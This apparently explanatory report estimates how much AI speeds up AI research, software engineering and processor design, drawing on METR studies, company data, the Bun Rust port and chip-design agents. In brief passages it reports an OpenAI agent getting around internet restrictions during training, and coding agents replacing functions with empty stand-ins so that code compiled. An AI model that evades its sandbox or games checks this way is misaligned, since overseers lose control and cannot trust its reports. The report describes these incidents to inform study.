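The difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2" matters because Anthropic has promised to act when AI speeds up its research enough. An AI company may therefore have reasons to understate its acceleration as well as to exaggerate it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

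On the day METR published, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including how the company stands against its safety policy. Cunningham and colleagues have listed the figures that outsiders most need: how fast training methods are becoming more efficient, how research spending is split between people, experiments and AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Without those figures, Anthropic's analysis would add another expert opinion, but nobody could use it to check METR's opinion.

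### How staff can report a twelvefold gain

Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They had reported half that gain with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because they came mainly from informal polls on the messaging service Slack, which people answered with little effort. In a review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) had similarly criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, its coarse questions and the way it framed them.

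People also mean different things by productivity. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. Suppose a researcher used to draw one chart a day by hand and now has AI draw twelve. The research gains much less than a factor of 12, because the researcher had skipped the other eleven charts as not worth the time.

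Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a stricter definition, under which AI makes a company four times as productive if the company would be equally happy to give up AI and instead have every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour. The extra speed would have to apply to meetings and thinking as well as to coding. The post calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were achieving this. We can't tell from a Slack poll whether the people who answered "12" had such a strict definition in mind.

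Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Anthropic says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, estimated that coding agents had still more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagree with that estimate, which assumes that each line of code is as useful and concise as before 2025.

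Even a real twelvefold gain in programming speed would speed up progress on the capabilities index by much less. The AI Futures Model describes a research cycle of five days' programming and five days' computing. Programming 12 times as fast would cut that cycle from ten days to 5.4, making research 1.85 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of model improvement to research into better methods, and the rest to more training compute and data. If the rest goes no faster, overall progress would be 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as before.

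This matches the share of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, but the match proves little because the equal split between programming and computing is invented. The two figures are still compatible, since staff could be right about their coding, METR could be right about the models, and most of the difference could come from time spent waiting for experiments.

### How much research AI does by itself

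People at Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and only slightly by doing research on its own. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model without human help. METR saw some signs that AI's independent contributions would soon matter more.

The companies' own measures also show rapid growth from a low level. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. In the same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People at OpenAI still direct the work and set the priorities.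 The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

AI has improved most where a computer can check the result. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025 and that Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Timing the code is enough to judge this kind of work, but a new research finding can't be judged that way.

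In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and Anthropic has trained stronger models since. Still, the agents succeeded at engineering but failed at judgement, which matches METR's description of how work is divided at Anthropic.

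Naam reads OpenAI's data more sceptically. In September he judged that the success of OpenAI's models on real research tasks had been flat, so he saw no sign of an intelligence explosion. OpenAI's figures for October weaken that reading, because its agents had become much more likely to finish long tasks without help. But they were still reliable only on short tasks, which supports Naam's view that people have to supervise most of the work.

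This is consistent with METR's main estimate, because assistants can greatly speed up research without replacing anyone. But it weakens predictions that assume AI will soon run the research itself. If people must choose the experiments and check the conclusions, AI can speed up the work only until people spend all their time on those tasks.

### When faster research sustains itself

Whether the feedback loop between better AI and faster research keeps accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep getting faster without extra researchers, chips or other outside inputs.

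A hypothetical company stops hiring and buying computers. It takes 12 months to double the efficiency of its training methods, and each further doubling takes twice as much research as the last. But each doubling produces better AI, which speeds up the research. The table shows how long successive doublings take, depending on how much faster research becomes with each doubling.

| Gain in research speed per doubling | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | All four |
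|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | 15 years |
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 16 | 21 | 28 | 6.5 years |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 4 years |
| 2.5 times | 12 months | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 3 years |

With a gain of 1.5 times, each doubling still takes longer than the one before, but the company finishes four doublings in less than half the time it would need without AI. At 2 times, AI's help exactly offsets the growing difficulty, and above that each doubling is faster than the last.

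Cunningham and colleagues express the threshold in points on Epoch's index. They multiply three quantities: how much efficiency improves for a given increase in research effort, how much research effort increases as AI gets more capable, and how much capability rises with efficiency. The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. They estimate that this requires each point on the index to make research at least 15% more productive. They calculate a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so a gain of 9% per point multiplies research productivity by about 1.5 per doubling, and a gain of 15% multiplies it by nearly 2. Their best estimate in September was therefore close to the second row of the table.

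The threshold is very uncertain because it is based on the assumption that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. The paper also cites an estimate that efficiency has been improving tenfold a year. If that is right and effort has still been tripling, the threshold falls to about 7%, and AI would already have passed it. The threshold could also be higher. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is really growing fivefold a year, companies are getting less progress for each unit of effort, and the threshold rises above 20%.

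METR's findings in November do not overturn the conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. METR measured how fast Anthropic's models improve. It did not publish how much each further improvement adds to research, and Anthropic did not hold its staff and computers fixed during that year. A company whose progress would fade without new chips could also have doubled its pace. The findings do make the conclusion less secure. Cunningham and colleagues already thought the 9% was rising, and METR then found a larger acceleration than it had expected, with no clear sign of diminishing returns. (Cunningham himself works at METR, so the paper and the study are not fully independent.)

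An acceleration could also sustain itself for a while and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will probably help more with some parts of training than with others. If training consisted of two equally expensive steps and AI could improve only one of them, the total cost could fall by at most half. Some steps also have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

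They also distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving algorithms, from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. The loop requires only the narrow ones. AI could therefore become extremely good at coding, mathematics and its own development while improving slowly at work that is harder to check. In that case, the automated coder might arrive early, years before a system that can design an aircraft.

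### What could delay the date

In the rough calculation for Epoch's index, growth in compute accounts for more than half of the yearly progress. Compute cannot keep growing more than fourfold a year indefinitely, because power stations and investors' money are limited. If its growth fell from 4.5-fold to about twofold a year and efficiency improved as before, the index would rise about 30% more slowly. The slowdown might be larger, since better training methods have also depended on growing compute.

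A shortage of computers for experiments would limit AI researchers directly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only a tenth of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If AI agents can propose and program ten times as many experiments, most of them will have to wait until the company buys more chips. It is unknown how far choosing experiments better could make up for a lack of chips. The paper cites only one attempt to estimate this, and it was inconclusive. Good training data could also run short, particularly for work that cannot be checked automatically, although some researchers expect better methods to get more out of existing data.

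METR found no sign that any of these limits would stop progress at Anthropic within 12 months. It is not confident in this finding, because its view of the limits changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding covers only the period to about autumn 2027.

Companies also slowed some of their own work in 2026. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. That month Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. According to the Press Trust of India (2026), OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable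 models, along with any use of them with tools. It intended to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

A pause like OpenAI's can slow research by stopping the company from training new models and by taking its best AI assistants away from its researchers. Delaying a public release instead postpones customers' access to a model that already exists, as when OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

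On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down. The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI among those who supported him, and President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, among those who disagreed. Anthropic had said in June that it would slow or pause only if its rivals verifiably did the same. METR's estimate for October shows no slowdown at Anthropic, but a few weeks was hardly enough time for one to appear in benchmark scores.

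The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, and pauses of that length would move a forecast date by about as much. Delaying a milestone until the mid-2030s would take a far greater slowdown. If AI would otherwise reach the milestone at the end of 2027, progress from November 2026 onwards would have to average about an eighth of its expected pace to delay it until mid-2035. If the expected date were January 2030, Lifland's August median for the automated coder, progress would have to average a little over a third of its expected pace over the same period.

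## What AI has changed in working software teams

A forecast date for the leading AI companies does not apply to everyone else, because those companies get new models first and their staff can use them heavily without worrying about the bill. To judge how far adoption trails capability, researchers have to study ordinary programmers. They have mostly timed individual tasks or counted what programmers produce. The gains are largest in the amount of code written and smaller in measures closer to a product that somebody uses.

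### METR's two trials

The best-known result comes from a randomised trial of early-2025 AI tools, which METR ran from February to June that year with 16 experienced programmers on open-source projects. According to Dubach's summary, the trial covered 246 real tasks, and programmers were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers thought it had made them 20% faster. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that AI did not help these programmers, but poor evidence of how much it slowed them down.

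METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both results are compatible with AI making no difference. They correspond to speedup factors of 1.2 and 1.04, which appeared as low estimates in the AI Futures Project's August calculations.

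METR thinks the second trial probably understates the gain. Many AI enthusiasts did not take part, especially as METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and between 30% and 50% of the programmers surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI saves a quarter of the programmer's time, but if the programmer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't help with, the trial will show no gain.

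A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a 6% speedup across all submitted tasks and 12% on those that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The missing tasks would therefore probably have raised the average, but nobody knows by how much. Timing tasks has also become harder, because some programmers now do other work while an agent runs and can't say how long each task took.

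Surveying programmers avoids these problems, but respondents may overstate their gains. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial measured a slowdown. Seven people claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

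### A company that set out to double its output

Company records cover a longer period and do not depend on memory. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer publicly set a target for engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged each month, with the help of AI, within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for checking before it becomes part of the program. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

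By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 submitted in early 2025. Something other than AI could have caused part of the increase, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their preferred estimate from this comparison is that starting to use AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46.

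The true effect could be higher or lower. The company did not choose at random who would use AI, and the keenest users may have been getting more productive anyway. But almost everybody was using more AI by early 2026, so subtracting the trend that colleagues shared may remove some of AI's own effect. Estimates of the average gain over all the months since adoption ranged from 14% to 42%, depending on the method.

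Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and had roughly doubled after nine months, so short experiments may miss most of the effect. Part of the later gain could also come from better models. Anthropic released two major ones during those months, and He and colleagues could not separate their effect from that of longer use.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in parts of the codebase created since 2022. In older parts the gain was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. An organisation with decades-old programs should therefore expect a smaller gain than this company's. The company also spent an unusual amount on AI, with its monthly spending on one tool rising from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, and the researchers regard their results as closer to an upper limit than an industry average.

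The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But none of these figures measures the value of the added code, and a larger pull request can add a feature that no customer wants.

### What reaches the user

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to trace the effect of AI tools from lines of code to finished software. Narayanan and Kapoor appear to draw on this study when they contrast code with releases. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, which made the comparison group less likely to include people already using AI privately.

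The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone until they finish.

| What the researchers counted | Output with AI, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

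The researchers also examined four places where people get software, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them, and the data cannot show which.

These results do not cover software that companies write for their own use, a large gap because many ordinary firms write little else. Developers may also adopt a new tool just as they begin a busy period. The researchers tried to correct for this by matching people on their previous 12 weeks of activity. They also ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI and found no similar jump.

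### Why fast coding gives a modest gain

Suppose a project takes 100 working days, 40 of them for coding, and AI makes the coding ten times as fast. Coding then takes four days and everything else still takes 60. The project takes 64 days, so it goes 1.56 times as fast. In general,

speed of the whole project = 1 ÷ ((1 − c) + c ÷ s)

where c is the share of time spent on coding and s is how many times faster coding becomes. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would go only 1.67 times as fast. The next table shows what would raise or lower the figure.

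| Change | Coding days | Other days | Total | Speed of project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 60 | 100 | 1 |
| Coding 10 times as fast | 4 | 60 | 64 | 1.6 |
| The same, plus 10 days checking AI's code | 4 | 70 | 74 | 1.4 |
| Coding 100 times as fast | 0.4 | 60 | 60.4 | 1.7 |
| Coding 10 times as fast, other work 1.5 times | 4 | 40 | 44 | 2.3 |
| Coding 10 times as fast, other work twice | 4 | 30 | 34 | 2.9 |
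| Coding 10 times as fast, other work 5 times | 4 | 12 | 16 | 6.3 |

Once coding is ten times as fast, making it 100 times as fast saves less than four more days, while shortening the other work by a third saves 20. But AI could take over most of the work without running the project alone. If design, testing and maintenance fell by a quarter, from 60 days to 45, people would be doing less than half of what they did before, which is enough to reach the adoption date in this example.

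The speedup also depends on how much of the project's time coding took to begin with. Narayanan and Kapoor cite shares from 9% to 61%, at which tenfold faster coding would make the whole project 1.1 to 2.2 times as fast. If commits are a fair measure of coding speed, the 2.8-fold rise in commits and 1.3-fold rise in releases on GitHub imply a share of about 36%, which is within that range. One pair of numbers isn't enough to confirm the formula, but the formula could easily explain why releases rose much less than commits.

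The formula assumes that people can spend the time they save on the remaining work. Demirer and colleagues use a stricter model, which holds the human effort at each later stage fixed. They estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for that effort, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. (An elasticity of zero would mean that extra code is useless without more human effort.) With that value, unlimited code multiplies the output of the next stage by at most

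(1 − θ)^(−1/3)

where θ is the percentage by which that stage's output rises when the amount of code rises by 1%. If θ is 0.5, an endless supply of code raises output by only 26%. Real teams can move people from coding to testing, so their limit is probably higher.

### What may stay with people

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain responsible for deciding what to build and accountable for the result, however good the models become. They add that both require a deep understanding of the code and the business.

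The work other than coding could even grow. Fortune (2026) describes a slide by Narayanan that shows software work as a hamburger whose patty, the coding, shrinks to a sliver while the buns swell. This could happen if teams take on larger projects because code takes less time to write. If the other work in the example grew from 60 days to 80, the team would finish in 84 days, only 1.2 times as fast as before, although it would have built something bigger.

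Accountability is the more durable part of the argument, but it doesn't determine how much work people do. An engineer can accept responsibility for a program after a month of reading its code or after a day of reviewing test results. The adoption date depends on how much people need to understand before they are willing to approve a program, and that could change as they come to trust the tools.

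### The Bun port

The strongest counterexample is the rewrite of Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026, AI agents finished translating it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the agents translated 535,496 lines in 11 days under his supervision. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The agents' work would have cost about $165,000 at public prices.

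Sumner and the model, an early version of Claude Fable 5, spent about three hours discussing how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and the model turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. One agent wrote each piece, two others checked it for faults without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a fourth made the corrections. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the writing took about two days. The agents spent most of the remaining time making the code compile and pass Bun's tests.

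Three work-years is nearly 2,000 times the 80% time horizon that METR had measured for Claude Mythos Preview. The result is easier to reconcile with that measurement because the agents never had to do the work as one long task. The job divided into files and error messages, and a program could check each repair. This fits Cotra's argument that AI can automate large projects early if they divide well into smaller tasks.

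The Bun rewrite is a weaker counterexample to Narayanan and Kapoor because the old program already specified what the new one should do, down to individual functions. Bun also had a test suite with more than a million checks, which worked unchanged on the new version because it was written in a third language. Bun's developers had therefore made most of the decisions, and done much of the verification, over the previous five years. Few new projects start with a complete, working version of the product they are meant to create.

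Sumner still had to supervise the agents. Early on, they undid one another's work, so he changed their instructions. Later they got code to compile by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a long explanation. He read much of the code and decided to merge it. The port still introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has since fixed.

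Delivering the code took longer than writing it. The team merged it on 14 May and spent the following weeks on security reviews and further automated testing. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, began using the new version on 17 June, and the team released it to everyone on 20 August, with many new features (Bun, 2026). The whole job took three and a half months instead of a year, a little over three times as fast in calendar time. If Claude Code's first use counts as delivery, it was about eight times as fast.

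Anthropic owns Bun and sells the model, so Sumner had an interest in a good result. Outsiders have confirmed parts of his account. Willison (2026) found the unreleased version of Bun inside his own copy of Claude Code, and Prisma, a company that hosts software, put the Rust version into production after testing it. Sumner's estimate that the job would have taken three engineers a year by hand is harder to check, because nobody did it that way.

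### When AI checks the work

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor may reply that AI will take over the outer layers too. At the company that He and colleagues studied, this had begun with code review. Pull requests more than tripled while the number of human reviewers rose by half, and the company closed most of the gap with automated reviewers.

| Type of review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
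| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |

Quality did not visibly decline. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of their changes, and AI-written changes were no more likely to lead to quick repairs. These crude measures miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain in five years, but they rule out a sudden collapse in quality and suggest that people can do less checking without immediate consequences.

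Human review also became rarer elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations and prominent developers working on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappears when contributors are weighted equally, so it probably comes from a few very prolific people. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

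The delivery layer is already shrinking in some teams. But some of these teams may have cut human review without automating verification, which means accepting more risk. That is easier for a company that can repair its website in an hour than for one that writes software for aircraft. There is much less evidence about the deciding layer, and in every case here people chose what to build.

### Jobs

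If AI were already doing most software engineering, it would probably show in employment, although cheaper software could also increase demand for engineers. Economists at the US Federal Reserve, cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, found that the number of software engineers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would without AI. Over three years, that would leave about 9% fewer jobs than otherwise. The estimate leaves out self-employed programmers, so the true loss may be smaller.

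Layoff announcements are poor evidence of adoption. Snap's chief executive cited AI when the company cut about 1,000 jobs in April 2026, and said that AI generated 65% of its new code. But an activist investor had been demanding savings, and the cuts did not fall mainly on programmers. New York State has asked companies since March 2025 to declare whether AI contributed to a mass layoff. By late May 2026 only one had said yes, in a filing that covered 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies may have reasons not to declare AI's role, but in a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI and only 2% because of AI they had put to use.

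Firms are more likely to respond to AI by hiring fewer people than by laying off staff. Employment will therefore change slowly, and steady employment today is a poor measure of how much code AI already writes.

### Executives' dates and the adoption lag

Technology executives have predicted when AI would do this work, and some of those dates have passed. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI in 2025 that could act as a mid-level engineer. At the end of that year, METR's 50% time horizon for a leading model was 5.9 hours. A mid-level engineer can take on work that lasts weeks, so the prediction failed on an ordinary reading. The Bun port fulfilled it a few months late, but only on a generous reading that counts closely supervised work with a clear specification.

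Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and nearly all of it within a year. Anthropic's own figure for May 2026 was "more than 80%". At the company in the study by He and colleagues, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by April 2026, seven months after Amodei's six-month window ended.

Elsewhere the share was much lower. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI wrote 29% of the Python functions that American developers put on GitHub. *Comprehension Audits* found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests at the end of its study period, which is a minimum because much AI use leaves no trace. Far more developers use the tools than these shares suggest. In a 2026 survey cited by He and colleagues, over 70% of developers said they used AI daily.

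The chief technology officer who demanded twice as many pull requests within a year did better than either of them, since the company reached the target in the tenth month. Unlike the other promises, this one concerned a single company's use of tools that mostly existed already, and its target was the number of pull requests, which staff could raise without finishing more products.

For coding alone, the lag between capability and adoption can be short. Agents that could write most of a company's routine code appeared during 2025, and one keen, well-funded firm was using them for most of its code within about a year. One to three years seems a reasonable estimate for similar firms, and longer for firms with old programs or strict approval rules. No study in this report found an ordinary company where AI does most of the software engineering, so the lag for the whole job can't be measured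 yet.

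## AI agents that design processors

Most of the evidence on how much hardware design AI can do comes from experiments in designing processors. Engineers test processor designs largely by simulation, so AI agents can attempt nearly the whole job on a computer, which they could not do for an aircraft.

### From specification to finished chip

Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) write in *Design Conductor* that bringing a leading-edge chip to market costs well over $400 million and takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months. They work at Verkor, a start-up that builds chip-design agents, and present these figures as common knowledge in the industry.

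Processor design starts with the architecture, which sets the chip's functions and how it divides area and power among them. A larger cache (a small, fast memory close to the processor), for example, reduces accesses to main memory but takes up space and leaks current. Before 2025, machine-learning models mostly predicted how well variants of a design would perform, so engineers could simulate fewer. Language models now also propose the variants. ArchAgent, a system described in *ArchAgent v2* (2026), wrote new rules for choosing which data a cache should discard. Within a month, its search found rules that made simulated processors 0.9% faster than the best existing rules did on a heavily studied set of single-core programs, and over 5.3% faster on multicore workloads from Google.

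Engineers then write the RTL code. Before 2025, language models could suggest short pieces of it, much as they did for software. In *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023), Chinese researchers instead generated a processor's circuits from examples of inputs and correct outputs. This took less than five hours, while they estimated that designing an equivalent processor by hand would take about 5,000 hours. The processor booted the Linux operating system and performed about as well as Intel's 80486SX from 1991. The manufactured chip ran at up to 300 MHz, according to Slashdot's *Chinese Researchers Used AI To Design RISC-V CPU In Under 5 Hours*.

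Verification means checking that the RTL does what the specification requires. Engineers simulate the design running test programs and compare the results with the correct ones. They also use formal verification, which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as a mathematical method for reviewing every state a group of circuits could reach. AI used to help mainly by choosing which tests to run. Agents now write the tests, trace failures to their causes and, in some projects, write proofs.

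To produce the physical layout, software turns the RTL into logic gates, positions them and draws the wires between them. In 2021 Google researchers described a reinforcement-learning system, later named AlphaChip, that placed the large blocks of a chip. Sequoia Capital, an investor in AI chip design, said in its announcement *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* that the system cut this step from months to hours. A group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the system and found that older optimisation methods often did as well or better. Google replied that the group had skipped the system's pre-training and used far less computing power. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its AI chips, but those designs are confidential, so outsiders could not repeat the comparison on them.

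At tape-out, the company sends the finished layout to the factory, which makes a set of masks (the plates that carry the chip's pattern) and then the chips. Engineers test the first chips, look for faults that simulation missed, and prepare for mass production. Agents can already write the firmware that this stage needs. It is much less clear whether they can find the fault in a chip that fails on the test bench, because the agent-designed processors of 2026 described below have not been manufactured.

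### A processor from 219 words

Verkor's Design Conductor organises language models into a team of agents and gives them access to chip-design software. In December 2025 Verkor gave it a 219-word specification for VerCore, a processor core that uses RISC-V, an open instruction set. (An instruction set is the list of commands a processor obeys.) The specification asked for a five-stage pipeline, which works like an assembly line: while the core carries out one instruction, it decodes the next and fetches the one after that. It also asked for a clock rate of 1.6 GHz and an average of no more than 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. The agents worked for 12 hours without help, in roughly this order:

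1. They wrote a design proposal and reviewed it by tracing example programs through the pipeline by hand.
2. They wrote the RTL for each module together with a test, and repaired the module until it passed.
3. They assembled the modules, ran programs on the complete design, and compared every result with that of Spike, a reference simulator for RISC-V.
4. When all the programs passed, they produced a layout, read the software's report on its timing, changed the RTL to make it faster, and tested it again.

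In one early run, the third value the design stored was wrong. An agent turned a recording of 403 signals into a table, followed it cycle by cycle, and found that when a program jumped to a new place in its code, the core failed to discard the instruction it had already fetched from the old place.

Timing faults are harder to repair because they come from distance and delay, not logic. Every signal must pass through its chain of gates within one clock cycle. At the target speed of 1.6 GHz, a cycle lasts 625 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), but the slowest path in the finished layout needed about 676, so the core reached only 1.48 GHz, 7.5% below the target.

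A processor with a faster clock can still be slower overall if it wastes more cycles on jumps. If one instruction in five is a jump and every other instruction takes one cycle, a design that wastes one cycle per jump averages 1.2 cycles per instruction, and a design that wastes two averages 1.4. The second design needs a clock 17% faster to match the first. The agents chose between the two designs by building versions of both all the way to layout, which human teams can rarely do.

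Krishna and colleagues report several failures. The agents often chose an arrangement that made the slowest path too long, and recognised the problem only after they saw the timing report. Once, when a layout missed its target, they began rebuilding the pipeline before looking for a simpler cause. They sometimes reasoned about RTL as if it were software that runs line by line, although the parts of a circuit all work at once. One agent concluded that fewer lines of code would give a shorter path through the chip. The specification also had to be very precise. Without the limit on cycles per instruction, the agents sometimes produced a significantly slower processor. Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced architects still need to guide the system.

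Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* compares the agent's 12 hours with the usual 18 to 36 months, but that range applies to the most complex commercial chips, while students build five-stage cores in university courses. The 5,000 hours in the Chinese study are a closer comparison, and the saving is still enormous by that measure.

TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* notes that nobody has manufactured VerCore. The layout also uses an academic model of a 7-nanometre process. The 1.48 GHz clock speed is therefore calculated rather than measured. Verkor says the core can run Linux, but the tests it describes use much smaller programs.

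### Larger and less familiar designs

Some people in the industry objected that the language models had probably seen open RISC-V designs in training. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) call this objection "specious" in *Design Conductor 2.0*, but their next project answers it better. In spring 2026 they asked a new version of the system to design hardware for TurboQuant, a Google method for compressing the data that a language model keeps in memory while it writes. They knew of no existing hardware for it. After 80 hours the agents had designed an accelerator with 5,129 arithmetic units and fitted it to an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure after manufacture. The largest tests of the complete system were simulations with a very short text.

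The new version ran on models released in April 2026 and could write its own detailed specification, which the December version could not do well. This was fast progress on the work closest to architecture. People at Verkor still chose the device, the clock rate, the number formats and the errors that the design could ignore. They wrote far more detailed instructions for another task, adding a function to an existing network switch. Commercial work often involves adding functions to existing designs, so the accelerator may make the agents seem to need less guidance than they do.

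Agents can also improve a complex processor that people designed. In *From Seed to BLOOM* (2026), agents spent less than a month improving BOOM, an open academic processor that reorders instructions to save time, as the fast cores in laptops and phones do. The new version was 2.34 times as fast on a standard set of demanding programs, because it completed 85% more instructions per cycle and had a 27% faster clock. Its area grew by 33%, so it did about 1.8 times as much work per unit of area. The agents could not alter the tests, which makes cheating less likely. But commercial cores have had far more engineering than BOOM and probably leave less room for improvement.

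In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote the RTL and did the detailed design, but a person set the goals, suggested the main architectural steps, approved the work and decided when to stop. The junior agents' recorded work included 115 simulations and 40 FPGA layouts but only four runs on a physical board.

### Frostbite

VerCore follows a textbook plan. Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, gave its agents the more open problem of finding a new kind of processor, and announced the result, Frostbite, in November 2026. Staff chose the programs the processor should run well and the criteria for judging it. The agents read research papers, built simple models of several architectures and selected one.

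The Frostbite chip treats a program as a graph and computes by applying local rules to pairs of connected nodes. Hardwareluxx's *Frostbite* explains that these pairs never overlap, so the chip can process many of them at once. An ordinary processor spends energy working out which instructions depend on one another, but Frostbite's compiler, which translates software for the chip, makes most of that work unnecessary. The chip has 16 identical tiles, and an idle tile can take work from its neighbours.

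*美国初创企业公布 AI 自研 CPU 架构 Frostbite，能效是传统处理器的 4.59 倍*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes the method of checking. The agents first wrote a 141-page design document in English, which the company deleted after the first RTL because many of its estimates were physically unrealistic. The agents then wrote the specification in ASL, a formal language the company had developed. Software can translate ASL into Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a mathematical argument only if every step follows. Hardwareluxx reports that the Lean code for the chip's 31 hardware blocks is more than 800,000 lines long.

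Proofs of this kind can show that a circuit meets its specification for every possible input, which no number of simulated tests can do. They also make it harder for an agent to reach a performance target by breaking a rule unnoticed. But the specification itself can be wrong, and a proof does not cover power consumption or manufacturing defects.

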